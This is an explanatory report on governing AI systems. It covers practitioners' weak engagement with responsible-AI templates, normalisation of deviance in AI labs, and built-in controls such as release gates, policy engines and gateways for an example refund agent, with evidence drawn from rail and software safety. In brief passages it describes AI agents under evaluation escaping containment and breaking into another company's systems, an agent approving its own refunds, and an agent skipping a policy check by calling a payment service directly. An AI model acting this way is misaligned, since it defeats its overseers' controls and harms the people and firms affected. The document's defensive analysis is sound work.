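More money for governance did little to help in an organisation that Nahar, Yang and colleagues observed between April and November 2023 for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). (RAI stands for responsible AI.) The organisation's governance team provided templates, training and personal coaching. The researchers sat in on 15 meetings and working sessions and spoke to developers, data scientists and governance staff.

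Most people outside the governance team did as little as they could. One data scientist filled in the part of a template that helped her trace data sources but skipped the sections on fairness and validation. Another team completed its risk templates after the work was over, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns with a project, the data scientist immediately said there were none. In project meetings, people treated responsible AI as a low risk compared with client deadlines.

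Deadlines were only part of the reason. Many staff also misunderstood what the forms were for, and more time would not have changed that. They thought responsible AI was about race and gender, so they assumed a project involving neither raised no concerns, and overlooked privacy and safety.

This weakens the case for hiring more reviewers. A reviewer learns much of what they know about a system from the people who build it, and if those people fill in the form without thinking, the reviewer spends five hours judging a poor description. Making the form compulsory would at least get it filled in. One developer said she would use the templates only if the organisation required it. But the team that completed its templates afterwards shows that a completed form can be of little value.

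Nahar and colleagues tried a different remedy, using AI to write short, surprising stories about harm that a participant's own system might cause. They tested the stories on 29 practitioners. Those who read them spent about ten times as long looking for harms as those who read more generic stories, and identified five times as many new categories of harm. This is a large effect from a small intervention, and suggests that governance can improve a good deal by changing how people think. But the study measured what people did in a session with no client waiting. The earlier observations also have limits, since they came from a single organisation where the researchers could not record meetings and relied on notes.

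### Does AI development show normalisation of deviance?

These cases resemble the drift that safety engineers describe in other industries. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that leading AI companies are subject to the same forces that preceded the Challenger disaster, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. They identify four mechanisms:

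- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle, until people who urge caution have to prove that something is dangerous.
- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them, simply because different departments know different things.
- Erosion of independent oversight occurs as regulators come to trust and depend on the companies they regulate. Boeing employees, for example, did much of the certification work that the US aviation regulator was supposed to oversee.

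Most of the evidence that Barkett and colleagues give for AI shows that the conditions for drift are present. Developers compete fiercely, safety researchers have resigned in public, and companies write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. None of this shows that any standard has fallen. Their claim that oversight has eroded is especially hard to support, because oversight can erode only if it was once stronger, and they call AI governance "embryonic".

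Barkett and colleagues do cite one serious, documented failure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their containment and broke into another company's live systems, in what became known as the Hugging Face incident. This was plainly a lapse, but it would count as normalised deviance only if staff had already seen smaller escapes and come to accept them, as NASA's engineers came to accept damaged O-rings. Barkett and colleagues do not provide a history of such escapes being accepted.

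Anthropic's decision about Opus 4.6 only partly matches the description given by Barkett and colleagues. They want the authority to halt a release to be independent of the authority to ship it, but the chief executive who helped decide whether the model was safe enough also runs the business that sells it. However, a separate team's criticism reached both decision-makers, and Anthropic published its doubts, so it is hard to call the decision secretive.

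Barkett and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They say they have no "smoking gun", and that one would also expect resignations and revised safety policies from organisations that are learning. They note that AI companies talk about their own risks far more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage. They think awareness is not enough while the pressures remain, but admit that this is easier to assert than to verify. Their paper is best read as a plausible hypothesis, with reasons to test it.

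### What data would show erosion?

Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions of companies' safety policies. If companies are learning, changes should follow new safety information. If they are normalising deviance, the rules should become more permissive, and changes should follow competitors' launches.

The timing of policy changes will be difficult to interpret. Robinson oversaw reports for 12 launches in three and a half years, or about one every 15 weeks. If four companies each launched models at that pace, there would be a launch roughly every four weeks, so almost any policy change would come soon after a competitor's launch.

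The direction of change can be ambiguous too. Anthropic changed its methods in at least three ways around the release of Opus 4.6.

| Change | Likely effect | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lowered the failure count that signals danger in the virology trial from 4.5 to 1.8 | Makes it easier to clear a model | The new figure better reflects practical obstacles |
| Surveyed a wider range of staff instead of mainly heavy users | Probably makes it easier to clear a model | Heavy users may do work that is unusually easy to automate |
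| Promised a written safety case for every frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5 | Makes the process stricter | Subjective judgements are hard to rely on |

A critic could say that two of the three steps were towards laxity, and a defender could reply that there were sensible reasons for all three. One model's release is too little evidence to show a trend either way.

Companies' internal records would be more useful than published policies. For each release, a company could list the tests it planned, the ones it shortened or dropped, how long decision-makers had the results before deciding, and whether anyone changed a threshold after seeing the scores. Erosion would appear as a rising share of dropped tests or late threshold changes over several years, especially before fixed launch dates. The records would have to include launches where nothing went wrong, because studying only failures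 would repeat the main weakness of the research on drift.

Measuring only the hours spent on testing could mislead, because AI now does some of the work faster. A fairer measure is the share of faults the process catches. A company could track this by planting known faults in its systems or test results without telling reviewers which ones were planted. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 90% to 70%, it would need to plant about 60 faults before the fall and 60 after it. A developer that planted five faults per release would need 24 releases, or about seven years at the pace of Robinson's reports. The example firm reviews 54 changes a month, so it could plant enough faults in 20 months by putting one in about one in nine reviews.

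## How does a control built into infrastructure work?

To create a built-in control, an organisation turns a duty into a rule a computer can test, supplies the data for the test, and places the test at a point the work must pass through. It also needs a record of each decision and a way to grant exceptions.

The example firm's customer-service agent, which can pay refunds, is a convenient case to follow from beginning to end.

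### Turning a duty into a rule

A duty can come from a law or from an organisation's own policy. The EU's AI Act, for instance, requires high-risk AI systems to keep automatic logs and to let people oversee them. A refund agent is probably not high-risk, so the example firm's duty comes from its own policy, which might say that AI systems must not give away large sums without a person's approval.

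No computer can test that sentence as it stands. The firm has to decide what counts as large, whether a voucher is money, and whether three refunds of £150 on one order are one large sum or three small ones. Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes writing out seven items for every control, which exposes gaps like these. For the refund duty they might be:

| Item | Refund control |
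|---|---|
| Who acts | Any AI system |
| Action | Paying a refund, in money or vouchers |
| What it affects | The firm's payment account |
| Condition | Refunds on the order would total more than £200, and no employee has approved this one |
| Decision | Hold the refund and pass it to a person |
| Evidence | An entry in the decision log |
| Owner | The head of customer service |

Small mistakes are easy to make at this stage. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds are "limited to $500 or less", but the rule beneath that sentence permits only amounts below $500, so the software would deny a refund of exactly $500. This mistake is harmless, but the software would run without an error message, so somebody has to compare the rule with the sentence to notice it.

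AI models can write these rules, with mixed results. *AutoCedar* (2026) covers 200 tasks with a known correct answer in Cedar, a language for access rules. A model working alone wrote a rule equivalent to the correct one 66% of the time. When software checked the rules and sent errors back to the model for repair, the figure rose to 89%. About one rule in nine was still wrong, so a person who understands the duty should read the result.

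### Two rules for the refund agent

The firm needs one rule for releasing the agent and another for each refund. A release gate is an enforcement point that a new or changed AI system must pass before anyone can use it. The firm's gate requires a recent evaluation, which might be several hundred test conversations, including some in which the customer lies about an order.

```
RELEASE GATE
Allow version V of an AI system to go live if:
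    V's model is on the register of approved models, and
    a passing evaluation covers the same model, tools
        and permissions as V, and
    that evaluation is less than 90 days old.
Otherwise refuse.
```

```
REFUND RULE
When an AI system requests a refund:
    If the order number is missing, or the amount is not
        a number above zero, refuse.
    Total = this refund + earlier refunds on the same order.
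    If the total is £200 or less, pay.
    If an employee has approved this refund, pay.
    Otherwise hold it and pass it to the refunds team.
```

Suppose the agent passed its evaluation on 20 April. On 1 June its team rewrites the greeting. The evaluation is 42 days old and covers the same model, tools and permissions, so the gate lets the new version go live. That afternoon a customer returns an £80 kettle. There are no earlier refunds on the order, so the payment service pays the £80 without involving anyone.

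On 3 August the team rewrites the greeting again. The evaluation is now 105 days old, so the gate blocks the release until the agent passes a new one. The June version keeps running. A customer who has already received £120 on an order asks it for another £150 for a damaged table. That would bring the total to £270, so the payment service holds the request. An employee looks at the photographs, sees that they show a different table, and rejects the request.

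The gate acts only when somebody tries to release something. If the team had not changed the greeting, the agent could have kept running for years with its April evaluation. To prevent this, the firm would also have to apply the 90-day test to live systems every day. For 120 systems, that means at least 40 evaluations a month. If each evaluation took an expert five hours, the total would be 200 of the three reviewers' 300 hours. The gate saves expert time only if the evaluations are largely automatic, and somebody still has to design them, because the gate accepts easy evaluations as well as demanding ones.

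The £200 limit also determines how many refund requests staff have to review. Suppose the agent receives 400 requests a day and 5% of them exceed the limit. At three minutes each, an employee needs an hour to review them. If a lower limit caught 40% of requests, reviewing them would take eight hours, and the employee would probably start approving refunds without reading the requests.

### The log and the exceptions

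For the damaged table, the log might record the time, the agent's version, the order, the amount, the earlier refund, the decision, the reason and the employee's answer. It should also record which version of the rule applied. Otherwise, if the firm later raises the limit to £300, an auditor will wonder why the payment service held a request for £270.

A log is weak evidence if people can edit it undetected. In *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, Shaw (2026) describes Oathpost, a control system that Shaw built. Each entry in its log stores a short code calculated from the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the chain of codes. Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya (2026), in *VeriWeave Govern*, use the same method in a similar system, but point out that someone who controls the whole log can recalculate every code. The firm should therefore keep a copy of the latest code somewhere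 else.

Sometimes the firm will want to make a release that a rule blocks. For example, the August change might correct a false statement about customers' legal rights on a day when the evaluation software is broken. An exception would let the release go ahead. It should state the reason, the rule it waives, who asked for it, who approved it and when it ends.

Azure Policy, which applies rules to services in Microsoft's cloud, can record exceptions to those rules. In an example from Microsoft, the exception lists a requesting team, an approver, a ticket number and an expiry date. It is also categorised as a "waiver" if the organisation is temporarily accepting the breach, or as "mitigated" if the team has met the rule's purpose another way. After the expiry date, the software keeps the record but applies the rule again.

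The expiry date and the names are optional, however, so an organisation that leaves them blank can end up with a permanent exemption that has no recorded owner. Azure also counts exempt items towards the overall compliance figure, so a manager should check the number of exemptions as well.

### Policy engines

The example firm could write the £200 limit into the payment service's own code. If it did this for every rule and all 120 systems, similar rules would be scattered through dozens of programs, and nobody could easily check that they were consistent.

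Policy as code means writing rules in a form that a machine can test and apply. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends treating such rules like software, with version numbers and tests before they take effect, because people cannot keep up with changes to rules held in spreadsheets and firewall settings. It also warns that a typical data access rule has fields for the user, the device and the data, but none for the action. Such a rule could confirm that the refund agent may use the payment service, but it would not check which action the agent is requesting.

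A policy engine is a program that applies these rules on behalf of other programs. Open Policy Agent, a free and widely used one, separates making a decision from enforcing it. The payment service would send it the facts of a refund as structured data. The engine would compare them with the rules and return a decision, which can be more than a yes or no, such as "hold" with a reason. The payment service would carry out the decision. This separation lets the firm change the limit in one place, but the engine cannot block a refund itself, so the refund goes through if the payment service does not enforce the decision.

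A rule meant to block requests can let one through when data is missing. In Open Policy Agent, a condition that refers to a missing value is undefined rather than false, and a rule with an undefined condition does not apply. Suppose the firm writes "block the refund if the amount is over £200" and a request arrives with no amount. The rule does not apply, so nothing stops the request. If the firm instead writes "pay the refund only if the amount is £200 or less", the same request is refused. Most people would read the two rules as equivalent, but the second is much safer when data is missing.

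Cedar takes the safer approach of denying any action that no rule permits. AWS's *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore* demonstrates this with an agent that may refund less than $1,000. The software permits a $500 refund and denies a $2,000 one. When one rule permits an action and another forbids it, the prohibition applies, so adding a more permissive rule can't accidentally lift a ban.

Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", but the example firm wants to send larger refunds to a person. *OpenKedge* (2026) adds this third outcome by marking certain rules as needing human review. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' system also sends a case to a person if no rule covers it or if a required document is missing or out of date. Weak documents cannot replace a required one, however many there are.

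A firm can test a new rule by recording what the rule would have done, without letting it block anything. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* recommends starting every new rule this way. The example firm might learn within a week that its proposed limit would send 160 refunds a day to the refunds team. The danger is that everyone forgets to switch the rule on, so it never stops anything.

### Where to place the controls

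The refund agent passes several points at which the firm could enforce a rule, and each allows different checks.

| Enforcement point | What it can check | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Build and release pipeline | The agent has a recent, passing evaluation | Mistakes after release |
| Register of approved models | The firm has approved the agent's model | Misuse of an approved model |
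| Identity and permissions | The agent may use the payment service | A bad refund from an agent with permission |
| Gateway between the agent and its tools | The amount, order and approval for each refund | Payments by a route that avoids the gateway |
| Spending and rate limits | The total paid in a day, or requests per minute | Unjustified refunds that stay within the limits |
| Monitoring and rollback | Refunds have become unusually large or frequent | Losses before the firm reacts |

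The release pipeline is the series of automatic steps that turns a developer's change into a running system. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews several designs for gates in such pipelines. One design checks evidence at five stages, from preparing the data to running the finished system, and blocks a model whose evidence is missing. Another requires fairness tests and human approval for high-risk systems but fewer checks for low-risk ones, much as a firm might sort cases for expert review.

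A register of approved models works only if it covers every way of launching a system. Microsoft's *Govern model router deployments with Azure Policy* describes a rule that applies whether a developer uses the website, the command line or another program. Administrators can set the approved-model rule to block a launch, record it without blocking it, or do nothing. Only people who hold one of two administrative roles can assign such rules, so a few administrators choose the setting.

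Permissions matter most for the employee's approval in the refund rule. If the agent's account can write to the table where the firm stores approvals, the agent can approve its own refunds. The firm can get the independent approval that DeBardeleben recommends by accepting approvals only from employees' own accounts. The AWS tutorial switches off the identity check to keep the example simple, so anyone with the gateway's address could request a refund of less than $1,000. AWS tells customers to switch the check on for real use.

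A gateway is a program that passes requests from an agent to its tools. It is the natural place for the refund rule because every request reaches it with the amount attached. Firms can also put checks in the agent's own code, on its network connection, or in a hook, a small program that a coding agent runs before it uses a tool. Shaw ran the same rules in all four places, but some places lacked information that certain rules needed. A web request, for example, has no field to record that one agent is acting for another. The network check could handle 1,173 of 1,540 test cases and the gateway only 345, although most of the gateway's shortfall came from how Shaw set up the tests.

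Each check gave the same answer as the check in the agent's code in the cases it could handle, except that the hook had a fault with extremely large numbers. The gateway was the slowest of the four, typically taking 92 milliseconds to decide on Shaw's laptop. That is negligible compared with the nine working days a team might wait for a busy human reviewer, though the reviewer considers far more than an amount and an order number.

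Spending limits cap the damage when the other rules are wrong. Suppose a fault makes the agent pay £199 to everyone who asks for a refund. Each payment obeys the £200 rule, and 400 of them would cost £79,600 in a day. If the firm normally pays £9,000 a day in refunds and sets a daily limit of £15,000, the payments stop after 75 customers. The limit also blocks legitimate refunds for the rest of the day, so somebody has to be available to raise it.

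Monitoring and rollback deal with problems that nobody wrote a rule for. The firm could run a new version in shadow, where it handles copies of real requests but its answers have no effect, and return to the old version if the results look wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a similar sequence for Agent Skills, Anthropic's add-on instructions for its models: validation, a trial in isolation, a shadow run, a gate and rollback. In a design that Nirujan and colleagues review, the software automatically quarantines or revokes a model that breaks a rule. Rollback does not recover refunds that customers have already received.

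### Voluntary and enforced compliance

A firm can have a good rule, a reliable policy engine and a complete log, and still let the agent decide whether to use them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls compliance voluntary if the agent can skip calling the engine, and enforced if every action must pass through it. Instructions in the agent's prompt are weaker than either, because they make a large refund less likely but include no check.

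Suppose the refund agent's code calls the engine before each payment, but the agent also has the password for the payment service. A developer could leave the call out of the next version, or an agent that can write and run its own code might contact the payment service directly. The firm can block unchecked payments in both cases by giving the password only to the gateway, without changing the rule.

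*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concludes that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. This is true of preventing a payment, but it slightly understates the value of voluntary checks. The firm could compare the list of payments with the list of engine decisions every night and count the payments made without a check. That would be too late to stop those payments, but the firm would know how often the agent skipped the check.

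Enforcement is also harder to establish than the definition suggests. The paper's example is a product from Kyvvu, where lead author Maurits Kaptein works, in which agents call the engine before each step. By the paper's definition, this is enforced only if agents cannot skip the call, and the product description does not make clear whether they can. The paper acknowledges that an agent able to run code might get around any such check, and recommends limiting or isolating that ability in high-risk uses.

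A firm that rents a complete agent from a vendor may be unable to prevent forbidden actions. If the vendor supplies only logs, the firm can detect these actions only after they happen.

### Why some rules need checking at run time

An evaluation before release can show that breaches are rare, but it cannot rule them out. If the refund agent never breaks the £200 rule in 1,000 test conversations, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, 1,000 real conversations a day would lead to three breaches. Real customers may also try things that the testers didn't.

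Some rules depend on what the agent has already done. Reading a customer's file is harmless, and so is sending an email to an outside address, but an agent that does one after the other may be leaking personal data. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* calls the sequence of steps an execution path and writes each rule as a function of the agent, its path so far, its proposed next action, and what the organisation's other agents have done. Ordinary access control uses only the agent and the type of action, so it can forbid all outside emails or none, but not just those sent after the agent has read a customer's file.

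Only three of the paper's eight example rules can run before a task starts. They check that nobody has altered the agent since its registration, that its paperwork is complete, and that the time is within permitted hours. Checking the hours only at the start seems doubtful, because a task that starts a minute before closing time could run past it. The other five rules need information from the task itself, such as whether a person has approved an outside message or how sensitive the data is that the agent has read.

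Checking the whole path at every step would be slow, so the engine can keep a short running summary instead. For the refund rule, this is the total already paid on the order. Some engines can't store this summary. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) notes that Cedar keeps no memory between requests, so the payment service would have to add up the earlier refunds and send the total each time. If two requests for £150 on the same order arrive at the same time, the service may calculate both totals before it records either payment, and pay £300. It can avoid this by handling each order's refunds one at a time.

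Rules can also return a probability of a breach instead of a plain yes or no. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities for each rule, the paper combines them as

*v* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

where *v* is the chance that the action breaks at least one of the *n* rules. With ten rules at 5% each, *v* is 40%, so the engine might block an action that no single rule would have blocked. The formula is correct only if the rules are independent. If all ten respond to the same suspicious word, the true chance could be as low as 5%. The paper recognises that rules can add up in this way, and says that Kyvvu's scores are not yet true probabilities, because nobody has enough labelled data to calibrate them. For now, a firm is probably better off with simple limits that its staff can explain.

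### Which duties suit run-time rules?

Koch offers a rubric of six criteria for deciding whether to enforce a duty while an AI system is running. A duty is a good candidate if:

- the firm must prevent the harm beforehand
- a machine can observe the relevant facts before the action
- the rule is precise
- applying it takes little social or ethical judgement
- mistakes are hard to undo
- the log can clearly show what happened

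Koch applies the rubric to five duties of an agent that buys supplies for a company.

| Duty | Suited to run-time enforcement | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Send purchase orders only to approved vendors | High | A restricted vendor list and a check before each order |
| Get human approval for purchases above €5,000 | High | An approval gate |
| Use only the systems needed for purchasing | High to medium | Narrow permissions and a check on each tool |
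| Make every change traceable and replayable | Medium to high | Automatic logging, then storage and replay |
| Keep supplier rankings fair, explainable and open to challenge | Low | Careful design, regular audits and human review |

This ranking depends mostly on how precise each rule is and how much judgement it requires. Software can compare a price with €5,000, but people disagree about what makes a ranking of suppliers fair. The company could replace fairness with a measurable rule, such as that no supplier may receive more than 40% of orders. That would be easy to enforce, but it would penalise a supplier that was better than the others. Koch warns against narrowing a broad duty into a misleading rule like this.

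The rubric gives no weights, so it is less helpful when the criteria conflict. Suppose the customer-service agent must not give advice that could injure someone. The harm is serious and irreversible, which is a reason for a check before every answer, but recognising dangerous advice takes judgement. Koch sends ambiguous or high-impact decisions to a person by default. This is sensible for a few cases a day, but if such cases are common, the firm again needs more reviewers.

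### How much of this has anyone tested?

Most of the research on these controls consists of designs and prototypes. Nirujan and colleagues found 44 studies that met their criteria for putting principles such as fairness and accountability into practice in working AI systems. Many present a design, a prototype or a controlled experiment, and fewer show long-term use in real operations. The two reviewers often disagreed about which studies qualified. Their agreement score at the full-text stage was 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so another pair might have chosen a different set.

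The wider literature is probably even less tested, because Nirujan and colleagues excluded purely conceptual papers. That rule might have excluded both of the main frameworks in this section. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* reports no experiments, and Koch says the rubric still needs testing on real agents. But companies may be using controls they have never written about.

Two of the studies that Nirujan and colleagues review looked at what developers do in public software projects. One examined 85 projects that used tools for fairness, privacy or explanation, and found that developers mostly logged ordinary technical information and rarely kept the fairness or privacy results. The other covered 53,925 projects and found that developers adopted simple tools for tracking experiments much more often than tools for checking a system after release. Like the start-up's developers, these developers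 apparently prefer tools that help them straight away.

Tests of complete control systems rely mainly on invented cases. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues tested their system on 60,000 artificial cases and recorded no wrongly permitted actions. The correct answers were part of the same artificial benchmark, so the test is better evidence that the software follows its rules than that the rules are good. They also tried 150 cases based on EU and Austrian regulations, on which two people independently gave identical answers. The rule-based engines were more cautious than the people on these cases, and a language model, Gemma 4 31B, came closer to the human answers than the engines did. Shaw also used artificial requests, and tested one system that Shaw had designed.

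According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), any customer has been able to use AgentCore's gateway rules since March 2026, and a refund limit like the example firm's takes a few lines of code. AWS's and Microsoft's documentation explains how to set up the controls but doesn't report how many harmful actions they stop or how many legitimate ones they block.

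## Do built-in controls prevent more failures than instructions and reviews?

In the best-measured cases, built-in controls have prevented far more failures than instructions and reviews did. Automatic brakes on British trains and safer programming tools at Google dealt with mistakes that decades of training and inspection had not stopped. But these controls target narrow, well-defined mistakes, and almost all the good evidence comes from outside AI.

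### The hierarchy of controls

*Hierarchy of Controls*, from NIOSH, the US institute for workplace safety research, ranks five ways of dealing with a workplace hazard from most to least effective: elimination, substitution, engineering controls, administrative controls and personal protective equipment. A workshop that cleans metal parts with a toxic solvent could stop cleaning them, switch to a safer solvent, put the work in a sealed cabinet, train staff to limit their exposure, or hand out masks. According to NIOSH (2016), the top three are more effective because they work "without significant human interaction".

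A built-in control on an AI system is most like the sealed cabinet, which is only third on the list. The example firm could eliminate its AI agent's bad refunds by having employees pay all refunds themselves. Evidence that built-in controls work better than instructions therefore does not show that they work better than doing without the system.

*Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review of 100 studies, broadly supports the ranking. Engineering controls reduced accidents more than other approaches, particularly when they did not depend on a worker's "decision-to-use". Safety regulation and enforcement also helped, but less. The review counts elimination and substitution as engineering controls, so it provides little evidence on how those three rank against each other. Only about a third of the studies were of high quality, and roughly two-fifths were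 of low quality. The review also found moderate to strong effects from combining several approaches, so adding a built-in control is no reason to stop training people.

### Trains that pass red signals

Train drivers occasionally pass red signals, even though the instruction to stop is clear and they know that ignoring it could kill them. To limit the consequences, Britain's railways installed the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which automatically applies the brakes when a train passes a protected red signal or approaches it too fast.

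The railways first tried TPWS in 1997, and sped up the work after a train passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in 1999, causing a crash that killed 31 people. The Train Protection Strategy Group (2015), in *The Strategy for the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS)*, reports that installation finished in 2003 and that TPWS eventually covered about 13,000 signals, 42% of the total, mainly where tracks meet.

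*Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans, 2020) lists every fatal collision, derailment and overrun from 1967 to 2019. The table groups Evans's figures into the years before and after 2002.

| Fatal accidents | 1967–2001 | 2002–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Train passed a red signal into the path of another train | 15 | 0 |
| Train passed a red signal behind another on the same track | 8 | 0 |
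| Excess speed, or overrunning the end of the line | 9 | 0 |
| Causes that automatic protection could not prevent | 47 | 2 |
| Distance travelled (billion train-kilometres) | 15.3 | 10.0 |

TPWS mainly targets the accidents in the top row. For 35 years they happened about once per billion train-kilometres, with no clear trend. At that rate, Britain could have expected about 9.8 more by 2019. If such accidents happen at random, the chance of having none is *e*^(−9.8), or about one in 18,000, so luck is unlikely to explain why there were none.

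Other improvements to the railway are a better explanation. Accidents that automatic protection could not prevent also fell, from five in the ten years before 2002 to two in the following 18 years, a drop of about 80% per kilometre. If the same improvements had reduced collisions at signals by as much, the expected number in Britain after 2001 would have been about two, and the chance of none roughly one in six.

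The timing still suggests that TPWS helped. Other accidents had been falling since the 1960s while collisions at junction signals had not, so whatever was making the railway safer seems to have done little to prevent these collisions until the late 1990s. But fatal accidents between trains on the same track stopped after 1986, more than a decade before TPWS, and most of the signals involved in that kind of accident still don't have it.

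The Train Protection Strategy Group credits the fall in risk to TPWS, the withdrawal of an old type of carriage and an industry-wide focus on red signals. RailStaff (2017) also mentions better briefing and driver training. The rail safety body RSSB estimates in its *Train Protection Strategy* (2024) that TPWS cut the risk from passing red signals, speeding and hitting buffers by 60%. That estimate is probably a fairer measure of the effect of TPWS than the drop from 15 deadly collisions to none.

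Drivers still make the mistake of passing red signals. According to RSSB, trains did so 306 times in 2024/25, 6% more than the year before. The Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS) works mostly by stopping the train before it reaches anything it could hit.

The run without a fatal collision ended in October 2024, when two trains collided head-on near Talerddig in Wales and a passenger died. The rail accident investigators' *Report 08/2026* (2026) found that one train had slid more than a kilometre past its stopping point with its brakes on. The rails were slippery, and neither of the train's two sanding devices had spread any sand on them.

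### Taking mistakes out of programmers' hands

Software is a closer comparison with AI because one control can apply to hundreds of products at once. *Developer Ecosystems for Software Safety* (Kern, 2024) describes how Google dealt with cross-site scripting, a common security flaw.

Suppose a shopper posts a product review that contains a few lines of program code. If the shop's website displays the text unchanged, other shoppers' browsers may run the code, which could then steal their data. Programmers can prevent this by cleaning the text before displaying it, but one omission can expose the whole site. A large website may have hundreds of places where text needs cleaning, each with its own rules, and the person who writes the page often can't tell whether a colleague has already cleaned the text.

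Google changed its programming tools so that the functions that build a web page accept only text marked as safe, and only approved functions can apply the mark. If a programmer uses ordinary text instead, the code won't compile. Programmers no longer have to remember to clean the text or know which rules apply. Google did the same for database queries, which its programmers can now assemble only from trusted pieces.

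Ten years earlier, Google had typically found tens of cross-site scripting flaws a year in each large web application, such as Gmail. By 2024 it was finding a low single-digit number across all the applications built with the new tools, and some of those were in older components that Google had exempted. Elsewhere, cross-site scripting was still second on a 2023 list of the most stubborn software weaknesses, despite decades of training, code inspection and testing. Bangert (2021), in *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, concludes that inspection and testing cannot show with much confidence that a complex application is free of the flaw.

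Google's approach also eases the shortage of reviewing time, because a small team of security engineers maintains the tools for many thousands of developers. Kern points out that an expert's assessment applies only to the version the expert read, while the tools check every version. The experts examine the tools closely instead of skimming each application.

Kern works at Google and gives rough numbers rather than yearly counts, so nobody outside the company can check how much of the fall came from other changes. Still, the fall from tens of flaws in one application to a handful across all of them is so large that better browsers or less thorough searching probably don't explain most of it.

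### Android's memory flaws

Android, Google's phone software, had a different recurring problem with memory-safety flaws, which let a program read or write parts of memory it should not touch, such as a part it has already released for another use. In the older languages C and C++, programmers have to avoid these flaws themselves, and someone who tidies up one part of a program can easily create a flaw in another part they have never seen. Newer languages such as Rust do most of this work for the programmer, and their tools reject code that breaks the rules.

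Around 2019 the Android team began writing more of its new code in memory-safe languages, while leaving most of the old code alone. Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024) reports that memory-safety flaws fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that the share dropped below 20% in 2025. The number of memory-safety flaws also fell, apart from a slight rise in 2023, so the share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

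This worked even though most of the code was still in the old languages, because flaws are concentrated in new code. People gradually find and fix the older ones. If a flaw lasts 2.5 years on average, the fraction left after *t* years is *e*^(−*t*/2.5). After five years that is about 14%, so five-year-old code has about a seventh as many flaws per line as new code. Once programmers stop adding flaws, the total falls without anyone rewriting the old code.

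The example firm should not assume that its older AI systems will improve in the same way. Nirujan and colleagues note that a machine learning system can get worse after release because the data it receives change, even while ordinary measures such as processor and memory use look normal. A control that applies only to new systems could leave the firm with old ones that are getting worse.

Vander Stoep estimates that Android's Rust code has 0.2 memory-safety flaws per million lines, compared with a historical figure of about 1,000 for C and C++. The Rust estimate is based on one flaw in five million lines, which the team fixed before any public release. Even at the top of the 95% range for a count of one, the Rust density would be about 900 times lower than the C and C++ figure. A bigger weakness is that much of the Rust code is recent, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

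Rust also made the programmers' work easier. Reviewers spent about 25% less time on each Rust change than on each C++ change, and the team had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Vander Stoep compared changes of similar size from overlapping groups of developers, but the developers may still have chosen Rust for simpler jobs.

More than 80% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2025 were not memory-safety bugs, so Rust's memory checks do not address them. The team still depends on people and other tools for those.

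### A gate with no published results

Google also controls which programs may run on Borg, the system that runs its online services. Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes a check that normally blocks a program unless its code has gone through the company's review process and Google's own build system has built the program from that code. Changes to a program's settings go through the same process. Without this check, an engineer with permission to release software could decide alone that a change was too small or too urgent for a colleague to review.

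In an emergency, an engineer can override the gate but must give a reason, and the central security team receives a notification. The software also checks at least once a day whether programs already running meet the current rules.

The gate works at a scale that people could not match. *How Google Does It* (Lees and Chuvakin, 2025) reports that Google launches more than four billion containers, or packaged programs, a week, which is about 6,600 a second. But neither account reports how many harmful releases the gate stopped or whether incidents became rarer, so they are good evidence that the gate covers many releases but almost no evidence that it prevents failures. The gate also cannot check whether the reviewer read the code carefully.

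Google says that human review before release does not suit some work, such as the iterative development of machine learning code. It uses other controls there, but the document does not describe them. This exception makes pre-release review harder to use as a model for governing AI.

### Do approval boards catch bad changes?

Many companies require a manager or a board from outside the team to approve software changes. This resembles expert review of AI systems, and there is some evidence on how well such approval works.

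DORA, a research programme that Google Cloud now publishes, surveys people who work in software. DORA's *Streamlining change approval* reports slower software delivery at organisations with this kind of outside approval, and no evidence that fewer of their changes failed. DORA suggests that slow approval encourages teams to release changes in large batches, which are riskier. It recommends review by a colleague during development, together with automatic tests.

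These are correlations between survey answers, and they could fail to show a real benefit. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work* mentions that some companies set up a board after a series of failures. Suppose 30% of a company's changes fail, it sets up a board, and the rate falls to 20%. If 20% is also normal for companies without boards, a survey would show no difference, even though the board had prevented a third of the failures.

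Other surveys suggest that the problem is sending every change to a board. Forrester's *The New Change Management* found that effective change management was associated with more reliable systems, but sending every change to a board regardless of risk was not.

The UK's financial regulator looked at company records as well as questionnaires for *Implementing Technology Change* (2021). According to HSF Kramer's *FCA publishes technology change management review* (2021), boards approved more than 90% of the major changes the regulator examined, and some had never rejected one. Most changes are harmless, so even a perfect board would approve most of them, and a high approval rate alone doesn't show that boards are rubber-stamping. Teams may also prepare better because they know a board will question them.

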